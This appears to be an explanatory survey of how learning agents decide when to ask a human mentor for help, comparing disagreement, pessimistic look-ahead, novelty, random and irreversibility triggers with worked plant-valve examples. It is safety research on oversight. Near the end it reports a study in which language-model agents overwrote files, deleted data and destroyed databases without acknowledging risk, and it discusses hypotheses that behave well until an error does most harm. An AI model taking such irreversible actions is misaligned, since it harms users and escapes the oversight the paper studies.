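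Suppose the inputs are vectors of length 1, and the inner product of any two is between −0.5 and 0.5. Each rule predicts the inner product of its weights and the input, so a rule whose weights equal one of these vectors predicts 1 for that vector and between −0.5 and 0.5 for each of the others. The learner asks about the vectors one at a time and always gets the answer 0. Each answer refutes the rule that predicted 1 for that vector, but none of the rules for vectors still to come, because their predictions were within the permitted error of 0.5. On every new vector, the rule with all weights equal to zero predicts 0 and the vector's own rule predicts 1, so the learner has to ask again.

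The number of requests is therefore at least the number of vectors in the collection, which grows exponentially with d. A standard argument with randomly chosen vectors shows that the collection can contain at least e^(d/16) vectors. With 200 features, that is about 268,000 requests, compared with 200 when the rule is exact. With 400 features, it is about 72 billion.

Even where this is practical, it gives little protection against late divergence. The tolerance has to cover the largest error the best hypothesis makes. A rule that is perfect until March and then outputs "delete" when the answer is "keep" makes the largest possible errors. If "delete" is 1 and "keep" is 0, the tolerance would have to be 1, and then no label could rule out any hypothesis.

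Wiener and El-Yaniv (2015) set a lower standard that a learner can meet without assuming that the truth is in its class. Their classifier learns from a training sample and may answer "don't know". With high probability, every other answer it gives matches that of the best hypothesis in the class. This protects the user from a learner that picked the wrong hypothesis. But if every rule in the filing agent's class ignores the audit, the best of them may delete drafts in March too, and an agent that meets this standard can confidently do the same.

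## Triggers that look beyond the current prediction

In the valve example, both hypotheses predict a normal reading every morning until day 100, so comparing today's predictions shows no disagreement. But h′ predicts from the start that opening A all year will destroy the seal, and a different trigger could use that prediction. A trigger could also respond to something other than the hypotheses, such as an unfamiliar input, a random draw, or an irreversible action.

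### Comparing plans

A *look-ahead trigger* compares the long-run outcomes that hypotheses predict for an action, not only the next prediction. To try this on the plant, suppose a day with A open scores 1 point and a day with B open scores 0.9. A leak closes the plant for the rest of the year, at 0.1 points a day. Suppose also that under h′ the limit of 50 openings applies all year. On the morning of day 1, the controller can already calculate the following scores:

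| Plan for the year | Score under h | Score under h′ |
|---|---|---|
| Open A every day | 365 | 126 |
| Open A for 50 days, then B | 334 | 334 |

The controller originally plans to open A every day. Its hypotheses differ by 239 points on the result of that plan, so a look-ahead trigger fires on day 1, 50 days before the last useful request. If the engineer mentions the limit, the controller can adopt the second plan. If the engineer only chooses that day's valve, the controller asks again the next day, and the engineer's choices protect the seal.

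The controller could also adopt the second plan without asking anyone, since that plan scores the same under both hypotheses. Doing so loses about 31 points if A is harmless.

### The pessimistic agent

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, design an agent that does some of each. It chooses the plan with the best worst case, and asks its mentor when the mentor might do much better. Its hypotheses are *world-models*, which predict observations and rewards from the whole history so far. Rewards lie between 0 and 1. At each step, the agent does the following:

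1. It ranks the world-models by weight and keeps the heaviest until their total weight exceeds β, which might be 0.95.
2. For each possible policy, it finds the lowest long-run value that any of these models predicts. It selects the policy for which this lowest value is highest, and calls that value Y.
3. It randomly draws one world-model and one model of the mentor, according to their weights, and calculates the value X of letting that mentor act in that world.
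4. It draws a positive random number Z, for example between 0 and 2. If X is greater than Y + Z, or if Y is 0, it asks the mentor to act. Otherwise it follows the policy from step 2.

Cohen and Hutter discount later rewards, but for the plant, averaging the daily score over the year is simpler. Suppose h has a weight of 0.9 and h′ has 0.1. With β = 0.95, the agent keeps both. The second plan has the best worst case, so Y is 334/365, or about 0.915.

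Suppose the controller assigns equal probability to the engineer opening A every day and to the engineer stopping after 50 days. With probability 0.45, it draws h together with an engineer who always opens A, which makes X equal to 1. No other draw gives an X above Y. Since Z is less than 0.09 about 4% of the time, the controller has about a 2% chance of asking on day 1. Whether or not it asks, it plans to stop using A after 50 days, so it protects the seal.

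If h′ had a weight of only 0.01, h's weight alone would exceed 95% and the controller would ignore h′. It would then expect the highest possible score from opening A every day. X could never exceed Y, so the controller would never ask, and the seal would fail.

The main safety theorem concerns events that have never happened, such as opening A for the 51st time. Suppose a world-model matches the true world exactly until such an event, E, happens and predicts zero reward forever afterwards. Until E happens, this disaster model and the true model fit the data equally well, so the ratio of their weights stays fixed. If β is close enough to 1, the agent keeps the disaster model in its set. Any policy that causes E then has a pessimistic value of 0, so the agent chooses another policy, or asks for help if every policy has a pessimistic value of 0.

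If the disaster model has a prior weight of w, the probability that the agent ever causes E for the first time by itself is at most

(1 − β)/w.

For w = 0.001 and β = 0.99999, this is 1%. Nobody has to describe E to the agent or even know about it, as long as the class of models includes one that detects E. The theorem works because no early data can separate the two models, which is also why a disagreement trigger fails.

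Cohen and Hutter also prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as its mentor and that its probability of asking tends to zero. Unlike an imitator, it can do better than the mentor. In one example, heads earns 1, tails earns 1/2, and the mentor flips a fair coin to choose. The agent learns to choose heads more than half the time. But these results hold only in the limit, and the paper gives no bound on the number of requests.

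### Delegating to avoid traps

*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) starts from a smaller example. An agent receives a reward of 1 each time it takes action a. If it takes action b, it enters a *trap*, where it receives 0 forever. In a second environment, b gives the reward and a leads to the trap. An agent that doesn't know which environment it is in cannot be sure of avoiding the trap, and no observation before acting would help. Kosoy notes that most theoretical guarantees for reinforcement learning either assume that no mistake is fatal or accept many fatal mistakes during training. Algorithms that explore at random eventually enter every trap they encounter.

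Kosoy's agent can instead pass a decision to a mentor. Each of its hypotheses describes both the environment and how the mentor behaves there. The crucial assumption is that the mentor never enters a trap, and takes a best long-run action with a probability of more than some ε. The agent works as follows:

1. At the start of each interval, it draws a hypothesis according to the weights and adopts the best policy under that hypothesis.
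2. Before each action, it checks whether any remaining hypothesis implies that the mentor would never take this action in this state. If one does, it asks the mentor to act.
3. After each step, it updates the weights, using the mentor's choice as evidence, and discards any hypothesis whose weight has fallen below a threshold η.

In the plant example, suppose nobody can ever replace the seal, so losing it counts as a trap. An engineer who knows about the limit might open A on any of the first 50 days, but never for a 51st time. The controller therefore acts alone for 50 days and asks on the morning of day 51, the last time asking can help. If h′ described an engineer who never opened A, the controller would ask on day 1.

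The engineer's choice also gives evidence about which hypothesis is correct. Suppose that under h, the engineer would open A on day 51 with 90% probability. If the engineer opens B, the weight of h′ rises from 10% to 53%. After two more such answers it exceeds 99%, and with η = 0.01 the controller discards h. Opening A would refute h′ immediately.

The mentor's choice doesn't have this effect on Cohen and Hutter's agent, which updates its world-models only on observations and rewards. Cohen and Hutter don't assume that the mentor avoids disasters, so the agent learns from the choice only what the mentor tends to do. Kosoy's agent learns more from each request, but an engineer who had forgotten about the seal could lead it to discard the true hypothesis.

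Kosoy's limit on requests follows from how much they teach. When the agent asks about an action it wanted to take, hypotheses with a total weight of at least η imply that the mentor never takes it, while others with a weight of at least η give it a probability above ε. The mentor's choice therefore provides, on average, an amount of information of order ηε. With N equally likely hypotheses, the initial uncertainty is ln N, so the expected number of requests is at most of order

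ln N / (ηε).

The threshold has to be low, however, because the agent might discard the true hypothesis with probability up to η(N − 1). For 1,000 hypotheses, keeping that probability below 1% requires an η of about 0.00001. If ε is 0.1, the limit is then about seven million requests, up to a constant factor.

### Disasters that no data can refute

For any action available today and any later date, there is a counterpart to the disaster model in Cohen and Hutter's theorem. This hypothesis agrees with everything the agent has observed and predicts a disaster on that date if the agent takes the action. No data from before that date can refute it, or even reduce its weight relative to the truth.

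A class broad enough to include h′ may therefore also include its mirror image, m. Under m, the seal dries out from lack of use and fails on day 100 unless the controller has opened A on more than 50 days by then. Until day 100, m also predicts normal readings.

| Plan for the year | Score under h | Score under h′ | Score under m | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open A every day | 365 | 126 | 365 | 126 |
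| Open A for 50 days, then B | 334 | 334 | 121 | 121 |

By day 100, the controller either will or won't have opened A on more than 50 days, so every plan causes a leak under h′ or under m, and the controller no longer has a cautious plan that needs no request. If it asks whenever no plan is safe under all its remaining hypotheses, it asks every morning from day 1 to day 100. What happens on day 100 will refute h′ or m, but the class may contain another such pair for day 200 and another for day 300, and if there is a pair for every date, the controller never acts without asking.

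Cohen and Hutter's rule responds less drastically. If h has a weight of 0.8 and the others 0.1 each, the probability of asking on day 1 rises from about 2% to about 28%. But adding m also changes what the controller does when it doesn't ask. Opening A every day now has the better worst case by five points, so the controller goes back to its original plan and destroys the seal if h′ is true. The theorem doesn't prevent this, because none of these three models predicts zero reward as soon as the controller opens A for the 51st time.

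A trusted mentor can sometimes resolve such a standoff. In Kosoy's trap example, the agent suspects both actions and asks the mentor, who takes a. This shows that a is safe, so one request is enough. A choice by someone known to avoid disasters can therefore refute a prediction of a later disaster before its date, which data about the environment can't do. This works only if the mentor knows about the danger and the hypotheses imply different choices at some step. In the plant, an engineer who opens A on day 10 rules out neither h′ nor m.

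Without such a mentor, the prior can keep an agent following almost any policy. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) proves this for AIXI, an idealized Bayesian agent. For any computable policy, the paper constructs a prior under which departing from the policy very probably leads to "hell", meaning zero reward forever. AIXI then follows the policy unless it expects very little reward from doing so. A controller whose prior treated A as similarly dangerous would open B all year and never collect the evidence that A was harmless. Cohen and Hutter mention an earlier experiment in which extreme pessimism did more harm than good.

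### Ignoring unlikely hypotheses

The agent can act alone again if it ignores hypotheses with little weight, which is the purpose of β and η. Suppose h has a weight of 0.98, h′ has 0.015 and m has 0.005. With β = 0.99, the pessimistic controller keeps h and h′ and drops m. It opens A for 50 days, then B, and rarely asks.

If the weights of h′ and m are exchanged, with the same level of pessimism and the same readings, the controller keeps h and m. Opening A every day is the best plan under both, so the controller never defers, and the seal fails if h′ is true. Raising β to 0.999 makes the controller keep all three hypotheses, but then no plan is safe under all of them.

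The result therefore depends on whether h′ or m has more weight, and no reading before day 100 can settle that. The designer has to know something about seals, for example that they wear out from use more often than from lack of it. Cohen and Hutter also suggest letting the mentor act first, which removes models that make mistakes early but doesn't change the ratios between the weights of h, h′ and m.

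*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024) proves a guarantee of the same kind as the conservative imitator's. The true theory stays in use with probability at least 1 − δ if the cut-off is below δ times the theory's prior weight. If h′ is true, that weight is 0.015, so a 95% guarantee needs a cut-off below 0.00075. The controller would then have to keep m, whose weight of 0.005 is well above the cut-off. A cut-off high enough to exclude m would reduce the guarantee to less than 67%. In general, a cut-off that keeps the true hypothesis also keeps every false one with at least as much weight. The designer also has to guess the true hypothesis's prior weight, since knowing it would mean knowing which hypothesis is true.

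### Asking in unfamiliar states

A *novelty trigger* fires when the current input is unlike past inputs, whether or not the hypotheses disagree. This can help when the truth is outside the hypothesis class. For the learner that considered only straight lines, the trigger would have fired at 10 because 10 is far from 0 and 1.

The most developed theory of such triggers comes from Benjamin Plaut and co-workers at Berkeley. They use the "Heaven or Hell" problem to illustrate the basic difficulty. In this problem, one action leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. As in Kosoy's trap example, an agent can't tell which is which without trying one. If it ignores an untried action, it may miss heaven, but trying the action risks hell.

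Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, study an agent that can ask a mentor to show it what to do in the current state. The payoff at each step is the probability of avoiding catastrophe, meaning any irreparable harm, at that step. The product of the payoffs is the chance of avoiding catastrophe for the whole run. The agent never sees these probabilities and learns only from the mentor. Its *regret* is the mentor's chance of a safe run minus its own. The aim is for regret to approach zero, and for the share of steps at which the agent asks for help to shrink, as the run gets longer.

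This is more demanding than the usual aim in learning theory, which is only for the average regret per step to approach zero. An agent could meet that standard and still cause a catastrophe, since one terrible step hardly affects an average over a million steps.

The agent can learn from past requests only if states are related to one another in some way. The paper assumes *local generalization*, which means that an action the mentor chose in a similar state is nearly as safe in the current state as the action the mentor would choose now. If the two states are a distance d apart, the difference in safety is at most L × d, where L is a constant (not the step L of the last useful request). For example, a 3 mm spot and a 3.1 mm spot on an X-ray probably carry a similar risk of cancer.

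Even with this assumption, an agent that asks at a vanishing share of steps can be almost certain to cause a catastrophe. The proof divides the interval from 0 to 1 into many equal sections. In each section, one of two actions is perfectly safe and the other is slightly risky, and the agent can't infer from one section which action is safe in another.

Suppose there are 10,000 sections, L is 1, and the agent receives a million random inputs but asks only 1,000 times. It has to guess in at least 9,000 sections, and about half of those guesses are wrong. A wrong guess carries a risk of at most 1 in 20,000 per step, but the agent makes wrong guesses at about 450,000 steps. Its chance of a safe run is therefore only about 0.001%, compared with 100% for the mentor. So in the worst case, an agent either keeps asking at a substantial share of steps or is almost certain to cause a catastrophe.

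The remedy is to assume also that the mentor's policy belongs to a class simple enough for standard methods to learn. The algorithm has two parts:

- It runs an ordinary learning method, which weights the possible policies by how well they match the mentor's past answers. To get these answers, it asks at random steps.
- Before it takes the proposed action, it looks for the most similar past state in which it asked and the mentor chose that same action. If even this state is too far away, it asks.

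The first part limits the number of mistakes, and the second limits how dangerous each mistake can be. Plaut and colleagues prove that if n numbers describe each state and the run lasts T steps, regret is at most of order T^(−1/(2n+1)) log T, and the number of requests grows roughly as T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)).

Both assumptions are necessary. Without local generalization, a single mistake can be fatal, and the paper shows that learning then fails even for very simple policies. In the proof, the mentor takes one action in a single narrow section and the other everywhere else. An agent that rarely asks is unlikely to ask in that section, so it doesn't learn where the exception is.

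The 2024 paper covers only how to avoid catastrophe and leaves open whether an agent could also earn high reward without ever getting a second attempt. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* proves that it can, with a very similar algorithm. Here, regret is the total reward from a separate run in which the mentor makes every decision, minus the total reward from the agent's own run. This closes a gap in guarantees such as Rmax's, which count no further mistakes once the seal can't be saved. By the new measure, a controller that loses the seal on day 51 ends the year 208 points behind an engineer who respects the limit.

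Both regret and requests grow roughly as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), slightly slower than T. Over a million steps, the random requests alone take up about 3% of steps if one number describes the state (n = 1), and about 53% if ten do (n = 10). The paper says the algorithm isn't ready for practical use. The algorithm also relies on perfect measurements of the distance between states, which amounts to perfect detection of unfamiliar inputs, and nobody knows how to build that.

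### A day 51 that looks like day 50

On the morning of day 51, the plant controller receives a normal pressure reading, just as it did on day 50. If the reading is its only input, the two states are identical and a novelty trigger detects nothing new.

Adding the number of times the controller has opened A to the state doesn't solve the problem. Suppose the controller asks whenever this count is more than five away from every count at which it has already asked. It asks at 0, 6, 12 and so on up to 48, and each time the engineer opens A. On day 51 the count is 50, only two away from 48. The controller won't ask again until the count reaches 54, so it opens A without asking and loses the seal.

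The danger of opening A jumps from zero to certainty between the 50th and 51st openings. Local generalization then requires an L of at least 1 per opening, and the guarantee is useless unless the controller asks for help at every new count, which means every day while it uses A.

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* considers the same difficulty with X-rays. If the risk rose sharply for spots over 3 mm, a good description of the state would treat 3 mm and 3.1 mm as quite different. The agent needs only the distances implied by the description, not the description itself, but somebody has to know about the jump for those distances to be right. A designer who knew that the limit was 50 openings could simply program it in.

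The theory also assumes that the agent can observe everything that affects what happens next. A controller that could do this would see the wear on the seal, and a badly worn seal might look unfamiliar well before day 51. The example is hard because the wear is hidden. The filing agent has a similar problem, because a 30-day-old draft looks the same on 1 March as one did the day before, and the new obligation to keep it doesn't appear in the file.

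Novelty triggers are therefore most useful for hypotheses that diverge on a new kind of input, such as an American tank in sunshine. They can flag such an input even if every ensemble member relies on brightness. They help little with hypotheses that diverge after a certain date, unless something else in the agent's surroundings changes first.

### Asking at random or on a schedule

If an agent's requests for help don't depend on what it knows, like the random ones in the CoinRun experiment, its failure to recognize a danger can't prevent them. A plant controller that asks on a random 5% of days has a 93% chance of asking at least once by day 51, and a request by then saves the seal if the engineer explains the limit. Asking every 50 days guarantees a request in time and takes only seven requests a year.

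The schedule works because 51 days is a long time. If an answer were useful only during one week, the controller would have to ask at least once a week to catch it. Regular requests are also predictable. A harmful hypothesis of the kind Christiano describes, which predicts correctly until an error would do the most harm, could be wrong only on days without a request. Random requests could fall on any day, but each has only a small chance of coming at the right moment.

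When no member of an ensemble has learned the truth, random requests may be the only ones the agent makes. Suppose every member of the filing agent's ensemble would always delete old drafts, and the agent handles one draft a day, with a 5% chance of asking before it acts on each one. From 1 March, it wrongly deletes 19 drafts on average before its first request. The answer then contradicts every member, so the designer learns that the ensemble is wrong. Without random requests, the deletions would continue indefinitely.

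### Checking whether an action can be undone

An agent could also ask before doing anything irreversible, whatever its hypotheses predict. An answer can come too late only if something has happened that nobody can fix. *Designing for Doubt*, a 2026 paper on abstention in agents, points out that one early irreversible action can limit every later correction, so its harm includes everything that follows from it.

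Researchers have begun to build such checks for language-model agents. *Revisable by Design* (2026) sorts an agent's available actions into classes, from those that change nothing in the outside world to those that nobody can reverse at an acceptable cost. *POLAR* (2026) includes a baseline critic that reads one proposed action at a time and labels it "reversible" or "irreversible".

Some evidence suggests that even a simple check would catch many unsafe actions. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) analysed 2,518 agent runs. Of the unsafe actions it found, 75% were irreversible, and the agents took 97% without acknowledging any risk. The most common were overwriting files, deleting data and destroying databases. Almost none of the unsafe actions were necessary for the task, so asking first would rarely have delayed useful work. The agents also couldn't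 be relied on to repair the damage. In computer-use tasks, they recovered from their first mistake in 18% of cases when they noticed it and 16% when they didn't.

In the plant, however, no single opening of A looks irreversible, because the controller can close the valve again that evening. A critic that evaluates one action at a time would probably approve all 51 openings. A critic that accounted for wear would flag all 51, including the 50 harmless ones, because wear can't be undone.

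*POLAR*'s own method comes closer because it works backwards through a sequence of actions and looks for ways to undo them. One of its categories covers actions that are reversible only while some bound holds. An entry in this category could express the limit of 50 openings, but only if somebody who knew about the seal had written it.

Making an action reversible is sometimes easier than asking about it. With 90-day backups, for example, the filing agent's ordinary disagreement on 1 March comes in time to undo the mistake. The designer only needs to have guessed how long a mistake might take to show, without having thought of an audit. The plant has no such option, because closing A doesn't restore the seal, and under m even leaving A closed does permanent damage.

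### The triggers compared

The table compares these triggers in three cases. In the first, the hypotheses diverge while an answer can still prevent the harm. In the second, they diverge only after it is too late to ask. In the third, the hypotheses or models the agent compares are all wrong and never diverge.

| Trigger | Divergence in time | Divergence too late | No divergence within the set | Main cost |
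|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disagreement | Asks in time | Asks too late | Doesn't ask | Up to one request per false hypothesis |
| Look-ahead | Asks early or chooses a safer plan | Can do the same, if the true hypothesis has enough weight | Doesn't ask | Constant requests, unless a cut-off removes hypotheses |
| Novelty | Asks if the input is unfamiliar | Asks in time only if something looks unfamiliar before the harm | Asks if the input is unfamiliar | Requests at most steps when states are complex |
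| Random or scheduled | May miss the step that matters | May ask in time, which helps if the mentor explains the danger | Asks at its usual rate, which limits how long the error lasts | A fixed share of steps, needed or not |
| Irreversible actions | Asks if the action is irreversible | Asks in time if one recognizable action does the harm, but can miss gradual damage | Asks if the action is irreversible | Requests about many harmless actions |
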